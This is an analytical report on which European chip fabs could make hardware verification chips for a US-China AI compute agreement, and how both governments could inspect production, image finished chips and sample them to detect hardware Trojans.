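Taiwan plans stricter export controls, but they would probably not stop ESMC from making verification chips. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China as part of US trade deal*, economics minister Kung Ming-hsin said in October 2026 that Taiwan would add AI servers and cutting-edge semiconductors to its list of controlled goods. Sending restricted AI hardware to China would become a crime. He did not say when the changes would happen. A monitoring chip made at 12 or 22 nm is not cutting-edge, and a chip shipped directly from Germany to China is not a Taiwanese export in the usual sense.

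Taiwan's existing rules on customers and technology may matter more. In 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC, two of China's most important chip companies, on a list of buyers that its exporters need a permit to supply. Huawei makes many of the accelerators in Chinese data centres, so its engineers would probably have to help connect the verification chips. ESMC might be able to send Huawei the chips from Dresden, but TSMC staff in Taiwan could need a permit to send it technical files.

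Taiwan also restricts the transfer of manufacturing knowledge. Its National Security Act protects a list of core technologies that includes chip production at 14 nm and below, which could cover ESMC's 12 nm process. A Chinese inspector who watched the 12 nm line for weeks might learn some of its secrets, so TSMC would probably ask Taiwan's government before admitting one. It is unclear how the law would treat an inspector the company had invited.

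The 28/22 nm line, and perhaps the 16 nm process, should raise fewer objections. TSMC already makes chips at 16 nm and older nodes in Nanjing, China, where it imports American equipment under an annual US licence, according to The Tech Portal's *TSMC secures annual US licence to import chipmaking equipment for China operations* (2026). It would therefore be hard for Taipei to argue that Chinese visitors must never see technology that TSMC already uses in China.

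ESMC's more advanced process is its best technical argument, but it also has the most legal complications, including a new American rule. Since 19 November 2026, foundries have had to presume that a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip if it meets certain transistor-count criteria, unless an approved designer attests otherwise, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). Most designers with headquarters in China cannot overcome the presumption. A simple verification chip might have too few transistors to be affected, but a large guarantee processor designed jointly by Americans and Chinese might need an exemption.

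### Would either company take the order?

The revenue would not persuade either company to make the chips. At an assumed price of $3,000 a wafer, 4,100 wafers would bring in about $12 million, while ESMC's fab alone will cost more than €10 billion. Small orders are not unusual. TSMC made 11,895 products for 528 customers in 2023, according to NXP. But few customers would bring inspectors from two rival governments, and the chipmaker could lose far more than $12 million if one government later accused it of tampering.

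GlobalFoundries seems more likely than ESMC to agree. It is already spending money to attract customers who care about where and how their chips are made, and it could present verification work as proof of its security. The main complication is its defence customers and American owners. If the US government supported the agreement, the company would have little reason to refuse, but it would probably not accept an order that only Europe and China wanted.

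TSMC has reasons to be more cautious. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* reports that after the new American rule took effect, the company held back shipments to both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked their compliance. TSMC has not confirmed this, but it said it would follow the rule where it applies, according to trend's *TSMC setzt Aufträge für China-Chips aus*. A company that stops deliveries over doubts about compliance would want written approval from several governments before making chips for Chinese data centres. ESMC is also meant mainly to supply the car industry, and TSMC's partners in it may resist anything that disrupts the fab's first years. But TSMC has large interests in both the United States and China, so it would find a joint request from the two governments hard to refuse.

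Neither company appears to have discussed verification chips in public, so the judgments on willingness in this table are inferences.

| | GlobalFoundries Dresden | ESMC |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor chips and roots of trust | Good fit with existing processes | Probably a good fit at 28/22 nm |
| Taps and guarantee processors for server links | Possible at 22 nm, with compromises | Good fit at 16/12 nm, if the memory is available |
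| Capacity for ten million small chips | Under two days' output, but in a tight market | About three days' output once fully running |
| Willingness to take the order | Likely if Washington agrees | Possible if both governments ask and Taipei consents |
| Earliest realistic production | As soon as a design is ready | Late 2028 or 2029 |

GlobalFoundries' head start matters most for simple chips, because engineers could adapt OpenTitan for 22FDX while ESMC is still installing machines. A team of ten might need one to four years to design an open guarantee processor, and ESMC could be running by then.

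The parties could also use both fabs, with each making one of the redundant processors in a device. That would help if one company made a mistake or hid something, but the companies are not fully independent of each other. In October 2026, GlobalFoundries and TSMC announced a $2 billion agreement for GlobalFoundries to supply TSMC with silicon interposers, the thin slabs that connect chips inside a package (Combs, 2026, *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries and TSMC announce $2bn manufacturing agreement*). Both fabs are also in Dresden, so a German government decision or a long power cut in the city could stop both at once.

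## Could Infineon, X-FAB or IHP make the chips?

Infineon, X-FAB and IHP could each make some verification chips in Europe, but none could make the whole range. X-FAB is well suited to sensor chips and could probably make a simple root of trust. Infineon has sold billions of security chips, but it developed the newest ones with TSMC, and its own Dresden fab specialises in other products. IHP has published detailed files on its process, which would help two governments that distrust each other check a design, but its production line is very small. Guarantee processors and taps need denser logic than any of the three makes in Europe. The French-Italian company STMicroelectronics comes closer to that density, but it mostly makes its own products.

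### Where Infineon's security chips come from

Infineon has a lot of relevant experience. By June 2025 it had delivered more than 10 billion security controllers, the chips used in bank cards and passports, based on its Integrity Guard design, according to Silicon Saxony (2025), the industry association for the Dresden region. However, researchers have found serious flaws in some of Infineon's certified chips.

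Much of the manufacturing happens elsewhere. When Infineon (2022) introduced its first 28 nm security controller for payment cards, it said it had been developing such chips with TSMC. Infineon said that by December 2024 the 28 nm chips were also common in identity cards, transport tickets and embedded security. It does not appear to have named the fab, but TSMC has no working fab in Europe, so the wafers almost certainly come from Asia.

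The older generations are harder to trace. In 2022 Infineon blamed shortages of security chips on limited capacity at 90, 65 and 40 nm, and said that foundries were adding more. This suggests that it was buying many of those wafers from foundries too. In 2013 Infineon and GlobalFoundries agreed to develop a 40 nm flash process for car and security chips. GlobalFoundries was to run the process first in Singapore and later in Dresden. It is unclear whether it has made any of Infineon's security chips in Dresden as a result.

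Infineon could therefore design the chips even if another company made them. GlobalFoundries Dresden already makes chips at 40 nm, and ESMC, of which Infineon owns a tenth, should eventually offer 28 nm, so an Infineon security chip made in Dresden is quite plausible by the end of the decade. But the fab would be under American or Taiwanese ownership, so choosing Infineon would not by itself keep production under European control.

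The United States and China might also reject Infineon's existing designs, because each would want to inspect everything and the company keeps many details secret to protect its business and make attacks harder. Infineon could show them the design files under a confidentiality agreement, or its engineers could help adapt an open design such as OpenTitan. The second option would use the company's experience without asking either government to trust a closed product.

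### What Infineon could make in its own fab

Infineon's new Dresden fab opened in July 2026 and makes power semiconductors and analog/mixed-signal chips (Infineon, 2026). Power semiconductors switch and convert electricity, and mixed-signal chips combine analog and digital circuits. The fab cost €5 billion, including about €1 billion in subsidies (Stan, 2026). It doubles the site's capacity.

This equipment is poorly suited to a fast tap, but it could probably make sensor chips. Infineon says the new fab's products will include switches that both control and monitor the flow of electricity, and it expects to supply chips that deliver power to AI data centres. A verification sensor that measures an accelerator's power draw would sit in the same part of the server as those chips and use similar circuits.

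Infineon could add the sensor to a power chip that the server needs anyway. Technicians would have fewer parts to install, which matters if the agreement requires one sensor per accelerator. But a separate sensor could stay the same for years, while power chips change as customers ask for better efficiency, and inspectors would have to check each new version.

Capacity would not be a problem. If each sensor chip measured 10 mm² and 90% of them worked, ten million working chips would take about 1,600 wafers of 300 mm. Infineon's business model is a bigger obstacle, because the company is an integrated manufacturer and does not appear to advertise a service for making other companies' designs. Outside designers would need a process design kit (PDK), the files that describe a fab's process and the circuits it can make. Infineon's engineers would have to prepare a PDK for them and help them use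 it, or design the sensor themselves to a specification that both governments had agreed on.

Having Infineon both design and manufacture the chips would simplify the work but weaken a useful check. When one company designs a chip and another makes it, each can look for changes the other has made. At Infineon, the same managers would be responsible for both steps. The governments could partly restore the check by having a joint team design the chip and limiting Infineon's design work to the layout.

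Infineon does have a clear advantage in ownership. Its shares trade in Frankfurt, and no single shareholder or foreign government controls it. It also runs its fabs in Dresden and Villach, Austria, as what it calls "One Virtual Fab", which speeds up approval of the same process at both sites. If the Dresden fab had to stop work, Infineon might be able to continue production in Austria.

### Which X-FAB plant would do the work

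X-FAB is a foundry with more than 400 customers and no products of its own, so making chips to an outside design would be normal business for it. Its *Annual Report* for 2025 lists processes from 1 µm (1,000 nm) down to 110 nm. The company has six fabs, three in Germany and one each in France, Malaysia and Texas.

X-FAB has three fabs in Germany, but they are of limited use for this purpose. It is converting Erfurt from ordinary chips to microsystems, which combine electronics with tiny mechanical parts such as pressure sensors. Microsystem production there should start in 2029, according to heise online's *Globalfoundries receives 495 million euros for foundry expansion*. Itzehoe also specialises in microsystems. Dresden makes conventional chips but appears to work mainly at 350 nm and above. That might be enough for a simple sensor, but it would make even a modest processor large.

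X-FAB's best European site is probably the fab it bought in 2016 in Corbeil-Essonnes, near Paris, which appears to run its 110 nm process for chips with an insulating layer. France would therefore be the more likely host country if the two governments wanted X-FAB to make a root of trust in Europe. X-FAB does not seem to publish this fab's capacity.

Most of X-FAB's recent growth has been in Kuching, in the Malaysian state of Sarawak. The company expects a new cleanroom there to raise capacity from 30,000 to 40,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. The expansion roughly doubles the company's capacity for a popular 180 nm process that suits sensors. Its plant in Lubbock, Texas, makes silicon carbide power chips and would have no obvious role.

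An agreement would have to name the fab as well as the company, because X-FAB could otherwise move the work to its fab in Kuching, Malaysia, to save money. The United States and China might not object, since Malaysia also has substantial ties to both. But the arguments about European law and inspections would not automatically apply to a Malaysian host.

### What X-FAB could make

Sensor chips are the best match. The usual way to measure current is to put a very small resistor in the power line and measure the voltage across it. That voltage may be only a few millivolts, while the line carries tens or hundreds of volts. X-FAB's 180 nm and 110 nm processes can put circuits running at up to 375 volts next to amplifiers that handle a few millivolts, with insulating trenches between them. Chips made with these processes also work at up to 175°C, so heat inside a server should not be a problem.

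Ten million sensor chips of 10 mm² would take about 3,700 of X-FAB's 200 mm wafers, if 90% of the chips worked. X-FAB's Kuching fab could start that many wafers in three days once its expansion is complete. The French fab would take longer, but any commercial plant should be able to handle the order.

A root of trust would be harder to make because of its memory. In 2025 X-FAB made a new flash memory available for prototypes in its 110 nm process, and described it as its first "megabit" flash. If one block holds about one megabit, or 128 KiB, that is a sixteenth of the non-volatile memory in OpenTitan's second-generation design. Engineers could combine several blocks, shorten the software, or store encrypted software in a separate memory chip. Any of these should work, but the last would need careful protection against someone replacing the software with an older, flawed version.

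X-FAB's processes are too old for the digital part of a fast tap or for a guarantee processor that does much checking of its own. X-FAB might still make the sensors and mesh monitors that detect someone opening the tap's enclosure. The parties could then use a fab with newer processes only for the chip that needs them.

X-FAB keeps its processes available for an unusually long time. Some of its products have been in production for more than 20 years, according to its *Investor presentation* (2026). If an agreement lasted that long, replacement chips could be made with the same process as the originals, and inspectors could compare them directly. If the foundry retired the process, the parties would have to redesign the chip and examine it again.

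X-FAB tells investors that a customer needs at least 12 months to finalise a design for mass production. Its example is a car chip, and verification chips might need fewer reliability tests but more security tests. For a sensor, a reasonable guess is that the first delivery would come about two years after design starts.

Business conditions in 2026 also give X-FAB more reason to welcome a small new customer than a fab that is already full would have. Its second-quarter revenue fell 7% from a year earlier to $199.8 million, and it made a net loss of $14.8 million. These conditions may not last, since X-FAB's *Half Year Report 2026* (2026) describes more customers seeking capacity as Asian foundries fill up.

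### Who controls X-FAB

Two Belgian holding companies, Elex (25.0%) and Sensinnovat (24.9%), own almost half of X-FAB, according to the investor presentation. Shareholder records from FSMA (2025), the Belgian financial regulator, connect Elex to the businessman Roland Duchâtelet, and Sensinnovat to Rudi De Winter and Françoise Chombar. De Winter ran X-FAB until February 2026. Another holding company, XTRION, was X-FAB's parent until November 2023.

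X-FAB's shareholders appoint its directors by a simple majority of the votes cast. Some small shareholders never vote, so the two Belgian holdings could almost certainly choose the board if they acted together. Duchâtelet and De Winter have been business partners since at least 1990, but they could disagree about an order this politically sensitive.

Sarawak's government holds a smaller stake of 11.4% through a company controlled by its State Financial Secretary. He is one of X-FAB's eight directors, and the board's chair is a former state secretary of Sarawak. The state could not impose a decision on the Belgian owners, but it would learn of a major order early and might argue for making the chips in Kuching.

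X-FAB also depends heavily on one customer. Melexis, a Belgian car-sensor company that De Winter once ran, provided 43% of X-FAB's revenue in 2025. If Melexis complained that visits from foreign inspectors put its designs at risk, X-FAB's managers would have to take the complaint seriously. A separate work area or a fixed inspection schedule might satisfy Melexis.

### IHP's small public production line

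IHP belongs to the Leibniz Association, whose research institutes are jointly funded by Germany's federal and state governments. It has more than 350 employees and runs a pilot line around the clock for prototypes and small production runs (Herman, 2025, *Integrated Circuits design using open-source EDA tools and open-source PDK's*).

The institute's main open process works at 130 nm on 200 mm wafers. Its chips combine ordinary logic with silicon-germanium bipolar transistors, which can switch very fast. Europractice (2026), a service that gives universities and small companies access to fabs, lists IHP transistors with cut-off frequencies of up to 500 GHz. A transistor stops amplifying at roughly its cut-off frequency.

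Although IHP's process is 130 nm, those transistors might let it make the separate receiver that a 22 nm tap could need, as a chip that splits one fast stream into several slower ones. This is an inference, and such a receiver could be difficult to build because modern links often use four signal levels instead of two. Distinguishing four levels takes a lot of digital processing, which 130 nm logic does badly.

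IHP does not appear to publish its annual wafer output. Abachy's undated catalogue entry *SiGe:C BiCMOS Technology* describes production from a few dozen to several thousand chips in a 1,000 m² cleanroom. GlobalFoundries' current expansion in Dresden will add about 5,000 m² of cleanroom and laboratory space, five times the size of IHP's cleanroom.

Several thousand chips can fit on a few wafers, so that number may be less of a limit than it sounds. A 200 mm wafer holds about 840 chips of 34 mm², and about 720 of them would work at the defect rate assumed earlier. Ten million working chips would take about 13,800 wafers, far more than a pilot line could reasonably make. But if the agreement required only one device per server rack, the 140,000 devices needed would take fewer than 200 wafers. IHP might make that many over a year or so if it gave up some of its research work.

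Larger orders would need another fab. X-FAB announced in 2023 that it would license IHP's silicon-germanium technology for its own 130 nm process, intended for higher volumes. IHP could therefore develop and test a receiver before X-FAB made it in quantity, although it is unclear whether X-FAB has started volume production with this technology. The parties would have to check the chip again after production moved to X-FAB, since even closely related processes differ in details.

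### Security and Linux chips from IHP

Researchers have already used IHP to make two chips relevant to verification, a security module and a general-purpose processor that can run the Linux operating system. They designed both with mostly or entirely open-source tools, which could reduce dependence on the American companies that dominate commercial chip-design software.

The security module came from HEP, a German research project that began in 2021. *Evaluating an open-source hardware approach from HDL to GDS*, by Henkes, Reith and colleagues, describes a chip with a small open-source processor and a circuit for AES encryption. The team produced working chips in about a year and a half. It did not try to make them small or fast, and a software bug forced it to set a low target speed of 25 MHz.

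The second version measured 13.7 mm², of which its 256 KB of working memory took up 10.2 mm². These figures help check how large a European root of trust would be. At the same density, the working memory in OpenTitan's second-generation design would need about 11.4 mm². That would still allow a chip of reasonable size, but it is more than twice the earlier estimate of nearly 5 mm², probably because the estimate included only the memory cells and not the wiring and control circuits around them.

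Encryption circuits can reveal their keys through tiny changes in power use. To prevent this, the HEP team used masking, which splits secret values into random parts so that power use no longer depends directly on the key. The team built a tool that applies masking semi-automatically and tested the result on a programmable chip before sending the design to IHP. It also used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit meets its specification. The team found several bugs in the processor, and the proof of correct operation was "largely" complete, according to RISC-V International's *Research consortium sets standards in the field of open source hardware*.

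The module still lacked two essential parts of a root of trust, non-volatile memory and a trustworthy random number generator, because the team found no suitable open-source versions. Without good random numbers, the chip cannot safely create new keys.

HEP also found a security risk in the circuits that a fab uses for testing. Chip designers often connect internal registers into a chain so that test equipment can read their contents. The team showed on other chips that an attacker could find these registers with optical equipment and read sensitive data, even when access to the test mode was restricted. A verification chip needs thorough factory tests, so its designers would have to protect or permanently disable the test circuits afterwards.

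The Linux processor, Basilisk, shows that open tools can handle a much larger design. In *Basilisk*, Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2025) call it the largest chip yet designed with open-source tools from start to finish. It contains about 2.7 million gate equivalents, a measure of circuit size based on a simple logic gate. The team had to improve the tools considerably, which more than doubled the design's estimated speed and cut the area of its basic logic cells from 1.8 to 1.1 million gate equivalents.

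| | HEP security module, second version | Basilisk |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 13.7 mm² | 34 mm² |
| Processor | 32-bit | 64-bit, can run Linux |
| Speed | 25 MHz (target) | 62 MHz at normal voltage, 102 MHz at most |
| Design tools | Mostly open, with commercial tools for some steps | Open from source code to layout |
| PDK | IHP's proprietary version | IHP's open version |
| Missing security features | Non-volatile memory, random number generator | Root of trust, verified start-up |

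Basilisk normally runs slower than OpenTitan's first chip, which runs at 100 MHz. Basilisk's designers had expected 77 MHz, and it reached 102 MHz only when they raised the voltage from 1.2 to 1.64 volts. Its normal speed should still be enough to sign occasional records or process sensor readings. It could not handle server traffic, because its link to other chips carries only 62 megabits per second, about 13,000 times less than a server link.

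Its standby power is fairly low. The team measured an average leakage of 437 microwatts across ten chips, so an ordinary coin battery could power the idle chip for about two months. A tamper monitor would need to last much longer, but its designers could save power by keeping only a small part of the chip running.

Basilisk is not a security chip. *Basilisk* (2024), an earlier paper about the design, left an open root of trust and a verified start-up process for future work. Nobody appears to have combined the HEP module's protections, Basilisk's fully open design process and the missing memory in one chip. IHP's manufacturing process could be a good choice for trying this, but IHP currently offers a research prototype rather than a product that governments could order.

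### What an open PDK lets a government inspect

Most foundries provide their process design kits (PDKs) only under confidentiality agreements, but IHP has put its 130 nm PDK online. IHP's *Process Specifications* cover the main sequence of production steps, a cross-section of the chip, the thickness of its layers and the electrical limits that a wafer must meet. The kit also contains layout rules, models of the components and files for checking a finished design.

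American and Chinese engineers could each use these files to produce the layout from the same source code. If both used the same tool versions and settings, they should get the same layout, which they could compare with the file sent to IHP. For Basilisk, the main automated steps took about 26 hours on an older server processor, so a government could easily repeat them several times.

Engineers could also use the open files to extract the circuit from the layout and compare it with the original design, or to simulate an analog sensor and see whether its readings are accurate. Sauter and colleagues argue that an open process could let anyone check a whole chip step by step, without blindly trusting the companies involved. Their argument is strong for the design stage, but the PDK gives much less information about what happens in the fab.

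The fab changes the layout after the designer has finished it. It adjusts the shapes for printing and often adds unused pieces of metal to keep each layer flat. In the HEP project, the fab added this metal with proprietary tools. The inspectors would need the final mask files and an explanation of every difference from the layout they checked.

An open PDK also does not include the full manufacturing recipe. IHP can publish the order of the steps but not every temperature, chemical dose and machine setting. A saboteur might change the chemical treatment of a few transistors without moving any visible shapes. Inspectors could not use the public files to detect such a change or to prove that a particular wafer followed the published process.

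An attacker could also use the open files to plan a hardware Trojan that fits neatly among the legitimate circuits. But the American and Chinese intelligence services could probably obtain the files of a closed process, so secrecy would mainly exclude academics and smaller countries. For an agreement between governments that distrust each other, the extra independent checking that openness allows probably matters more than the protection secrecy offers.

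A closed PDK would not rule out a fab, because GlobalFoundries or ESMC could give both governments the same files in a secure room. But each government would have to trust that it had received a complete set, and outside researchers could not easily settle a dispute. With an open PDK, anyone who finds a problem can publish the evidence.

### What IHP could do first

IHP's open PDK is not ready for mass production. IHP calls it an "experimental preview" that is not yet intended for production, although customers have made significant quantities of chips with the underlying process. *Insights from Basilisk* (2024), however, describes the PDK as qualified for regular manufacturing runs. Both descriptions can be accurate if IHP will make open designs in its regular runs but will not yet promise the consistency that a large order requires.

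The institute could still make the first test chips. *Low Cost Open Source MPW Access with IHP 130nm BiCMOS OpenPDK* (Grabinski, 2025) reports that a basic order in its open programme includes 20 unpackaged chips. An order takes about six months if the chips use only ordinary transistors and eight months if they also use the faster bipolar ones. Abachy gives about ten weeks from receiving a design to shipping the cut chips, which probably excludes the wait for a shared run.

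Open designs could also solve the problem of other customers' secrets on shared wafers. Halfacree reports in *IHP Offers Open Source Chip Designs a Shot* that IHP has offered free places to non-commercial projects that publish their designs. If every design on the wafer were public, the inspectors could examine the whole mask. The parties would need to reserve a run for public designs only, because IHP also offers places to customers who want to keep their designs private, according to Grabinski.

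A small project at IHP would let both governments practise the whole process before they agreed on a final device. Their engineers could build the same layout, watch the wafers and try to break the finished chips. What they learned about inspection would still apply at a larger fab, even if the design had to change. IHP is publicly funded and has no shareholders who expect a profit, which should make the project easier, but the German authorities would almost certainly want to approve it.

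### How STMicroelectronics compares

STMicroelectronics has the most suitable technology of the European-controlled companies considered here. Its fab in Crolles, near Grenoble, makes 28 nm FD-SOI chips on 300 mm wafers. The transistors are similar to but slightly larger than those in GlobalFoundries' 22FDX process. The company can also add phase-change memory, which stores data by switching a material between two physical states and keeps it without power.

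That combination could produce a complete root of trust and the digital part of a server-link tap. STMicroelectronics has been developing an 18 nm version with Samsung, which would make a guarantee processor smaller. It also makes silicon-germanium chips at Crolles for optical links in data centres. The process used for these chips may suit a tap's fast receiver better than IHP's, because Crolles already manufactures at industrial scale.

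The French and Italian states control about 27.5% of STMicroelectronics through a holding company they own equally, so both governments would probably have to agree before the company took such a sensitive order. China might prefer these owners to an American parent company, but France and Italy are NATO members with their own intelligence services.

The main obstacle is STMicroelectronics' business model. The X-FAB presentation lists the company, like Infineon, as an integrated manufacturer, and its Crolles fab mostly makes its own products. A French service called CMP has long given universities and small companies access to STMicroelectronics' processes for prototypes, so the company has process design kits for outsiders and some experience supporting them. Making millions of chips while monitored by two rival governments would be a much larger commitment. STMicroelectronics also sells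 its own security chips, so its engineers could help with the design, but the company might hesitate to let inspectors near the production lines for those chips.

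## How could both governments check what a European fab produces?

Inspection could make it very hard for a European fab to alter verification chips without either government noticing, but it could not prove that every chip is unaltered. The best protection would be to watch production and take some finished chips apart in a laboratory. Laboratory checks work better on older, larger circuits, so they suit roots of trust and sensors more than taps. Neither method would reveal a weakness in the design that both governments had approved.

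*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats supply-chain compromise as the more serious threat from states, because a change made at the foundry can affect an entire production run. It also argues that protection against states need not be perfect if an attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, as with the International Atomic Energy Agency's tamper-evident safeguards. The same aim makes sense for a fab, because a host government that expected to be caught would have a strong reason not to tamper with production.

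### Watching production

Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body, the main governments separately, or both should oversee every site involved in production. The sites would check their staff for links to intelligence agencies and strictly limit access. Cameras would run continuously, and one representative of each major bloc would be present at all times. Where possible, the overseers would lock the machines to the approved design. Making anything else would require a representative's permission.

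After fabrication, someone other than the manufacturer would test every chip. Chips would go to randomly chosen testing sites in tamper-evident packaging. A small random sample, perhaps one in 1,000, would get much tougher checks. Testers would feed these chips unexpected inputs, attack them to see whether they disabled themselves, and photograph the circuits of some. Chips would also go to buyers at random, so a saboteur could not steer a bad batch to a particular data centre.

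Aarne and Petrie propose publishing the oversight rules, because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know the rules anyway. They also propose inviting intelligence agencies to try to compromise production and rewarding any that succeed. A small first batch from IHP or GlobalFoundries would be a good opportunity for this.

To get past all these measures, a saboteur would have to alter several machines unnoticed, rig the random allocation so that the bad chips reached a testing site under the saboteur's control, and hope that the final sample missed them. Aarne and Petrie think this would be extremely difficult, even for a small number of chips. A host government working with the fab's managers would find it easier, because the managers control the machines, staff files and production records. The independent tests matter most in that case, because they can take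 place outside the host country.

### Which measures would disturb a commercial fab?

Checking finished chips would cause the fab little trouble. Foundries already send wafers to other companies for packaging and testing, and the checks would not involve any other customer's chips.

Stationing inspectors in the fab would be a modest burden, but they would learn little by walking around. Each government would need five or six people to fill one post around the clock, in a Dresden fab that employs about 3,000. In a modern fab, closed boxes of up to 25 wafers travel along tracks under the ceiling, and the machines open them out of sight. The 4,100 wafers needed for ten million small chips would fill 164 of these boxes and take about three months to move through the fab.

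The inspectors would learn more from the production records, which show when each wafer was processed, on which machine, and with what settings. But these are the records a foundry most wants to protect, because they reveal how its process works. Inspectors who could search the whole system could also see what other customers were ordering. European export law may further limit what a Chinese inspector can see.

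Locking the machines would be the most disruptive measure, because in a fab with many customers a printing machine may switch designs many times a day, and an inspector would have to approve every switch. Locking up the masks would be easier. Each design has only a few dozen, they contain no information about other customers' chips, and both governments could examine them before and after use. Locking them up would prevent a saboteur from swapping a mask but not from changing a machine's settings.

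The fab could also prove that its records were unaltered while showing inspectors only some of them. *Silicon Provenance*, from the chip industry trade association SEMI, describes using digital signatures and hashes to connect design files, manufacturing data and finished chips. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone edits the file. The fab could give both governments a hash of each record as soon as the machine produced the record. Months later, the inspectors could choose a few boxes at random, ask for their full records and check them against the hashes. Records of other customers' wafers would stay private.

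A signature on a record shows who made the record and that nobody has changed it since, but the record may have been false from the start. SEMI therefore goes too far in suggesting that such methods prevent Trojans.

### Taking finished chips apart

Delayering means removing a chip's layers one by one and imaging each, to compare the chip with its design. A laboratory usually dissolves the plastic package with acid, then removes the layers by polishing, etching or bombarding them with ions. A scanning electron microscope photographs each layer in small tiles. Software stitches the tiles together, lines up the layers and identifies the wires and transistors. Both governments could easily afford the equipment, which can cost millions of dollars according to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on this kind of work.

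Inspectors would have an easier job than most of the researchers in the survey, who try to work out an unknown circuit. The inspectors would already have the approved layout and would only need to find differences between it and the images of the chip. Recovering the engineers' source code from the images is harder, and Baker and colleagues list it as an open research problem. The two governments could avoid that problem by agreeing on the layout first, which an open PDK would make easier.

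The main drawback of delayering is that it destroys the chip. X-rays can image a chip without damaging it, but current methods either need a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, or cannot show enough detail (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*). The chips that inspectors image in full will therefore not be the ones used in data centres.

### How well imaging has worked so far

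The best public test is Puschner, Moos and colleagues' *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which used four chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. One researcher had designed the chips during his doctorate, so the team had both the chips and their layouts. He could not alter the finished chips, so he altered the layouts instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains. Each layout then differed from its chip in ten places, as if a fab had tampered with the chip. His colleagues had to find the differences without knowing where they were.

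The changes involved standard cells, the small ready-made blocks that perform a chip's basic logic. In each chip, four changes imitated adding cells where there should have been only filler, and six imitated swapping one working cell for another. The searchers removed the silicon from the back of the chip, photographed the lowest layer and used software to compare it with the layout.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
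|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Extra cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Time to take the images | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were swapped cells at 28 nm. Dirt was part of the problem, because a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum. The researchers expected better results from a cleaner room and a microscope designed for chips. Even the 360 false alarms at 28 nm are manageable, because an analyst could look at each one.

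Dorschel and colleagues have since analysed the same images with better software, which compares the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell. It found every planted change at all four nodes, including the three that the first team missed. It also reduced false alarms at every node except 65 nm.

But Dorschel and colleagues also found pairs of cells that do different things and look the same in the images. The 28 nm chip had five such pairs, the 90 and 40 nm chips had one each, and the 65 nm chip had none that matched perfectly. Sharper images of the same kind may not help, because the cells' visible features are alike. A design team can identify these cells in advance and avoid them, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to have very little effect on the chip's size or speed. A joint American and Chinese team should make this a rule before it starts the layout.

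Both studies covered only part of what a hostile fab could do. They examined only the chip's lowest layer, so inspectors would also have to image the wiring above it, which takes longer. Dorschel and colleagues also assumed that the attacker would swap only standard cells. A fab that changed the chemical treatment of some transistors might leave no trace in ordinary images. More sensitive microscopy can reveal such changes, but applying it to a whole chip would be expensive.

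### What happens at smaller nodes

No comparable imaging test at 22 nm or below appears to be public, although intelligence agencies may well have done their own. Karadağ and colleagues describe a widening gap between academic research and modern chips. Many published results are also hard to confirm. Only 30 of the tools, image sets and other materials from the papers they surveyed were public, and they could reproduce the key results with just seven.

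Defences in a chip's design can make inspection easier but cannot replace it. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, the most relevant work on a newer process, 23 designers in four teams tried to make 7 nm layouts resistant to Trojans while three experts attacked them. Even the best layouts kept some weaknesses. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, reached a similar conclusion about more than 60 layouts. A common defence is to leave little empty space where a fab could add circuits, but some of the defences they tested still left thousands of ways to insert a Trojan.

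For the European fabs, this evidence favours older processes. X-FAB's 110 nm process and IHP's 130 nm process have larger features than any chip in the Puschner study, and GlobalFoundries Dresden's 40 and 55 nm processes are within the tested range. GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process is just outside that range. ESMC's 16/12 nm process is much further outside it and uses a different type of transistor, so inspectors would have to develop and test their methods first. This weakens ESMC's technical advantage. The governments could keep the secret keys in a separate chip made with an older process, but this would not stop a fast tap from dropping incriminating traffic.

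### How many chips to test

Suppose inspectors test a random share p of all chips, and n of the chips are compromised. The chance that they test at least one compromised chip is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each bad chip has a chance of 1 − p of escaping the sample, and multiplying that number by itself n times gives the chance that they all escape. If inspectors test one chip in 1,000, the results are:

| Compromised chips | Chance of testing at least one |
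|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Sampling is therefore good at catching large-scale cheating but very poor at catching a few compromised chips, and Aarne and Petrie point out that even one might be enough to steal a model. Allocating chips at random helps, since the thief would not know which data centre would receive the compromised one.

A fab would also struggle to alter just ten chips, because it processes whole wafers. A wafer yields about 2,425 working 25 mm² chips, so if a saboteur altered an entire wafer, inspectors would have a 91% chance of testing at least one of its chips. A saboteur who wanted only a few bad chips could more easily swap them in during packaging or transport.

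However, inspectors may test a bad chip without recognising it. A Trojan may stay dormant until it receives a secret signal, so the chip can pass every electrical test. Imaging might reveal the Trojan, but it looks the same in every chip, so inspectors who miss it in one will probably miss it in the next hundred. Inspectors with an even chance of recognising a particular Trojan would miss it half the time even if they tested every chip.

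Imaging is also slow. Puschner's team took 36 hours to image slightly less than 1 mm² of a 28 nm chip. At that speed, one layer of a 25 mm² chip would take about 39 days. Sampling one chip in 1,000 from an order of ten million would yield 10,000 chips, and imaging one layer of each would take one microscope more than 1,000 years. Faster microscopes exist, but Aarne and Petrie suggest imaging only some of the sampled chips.

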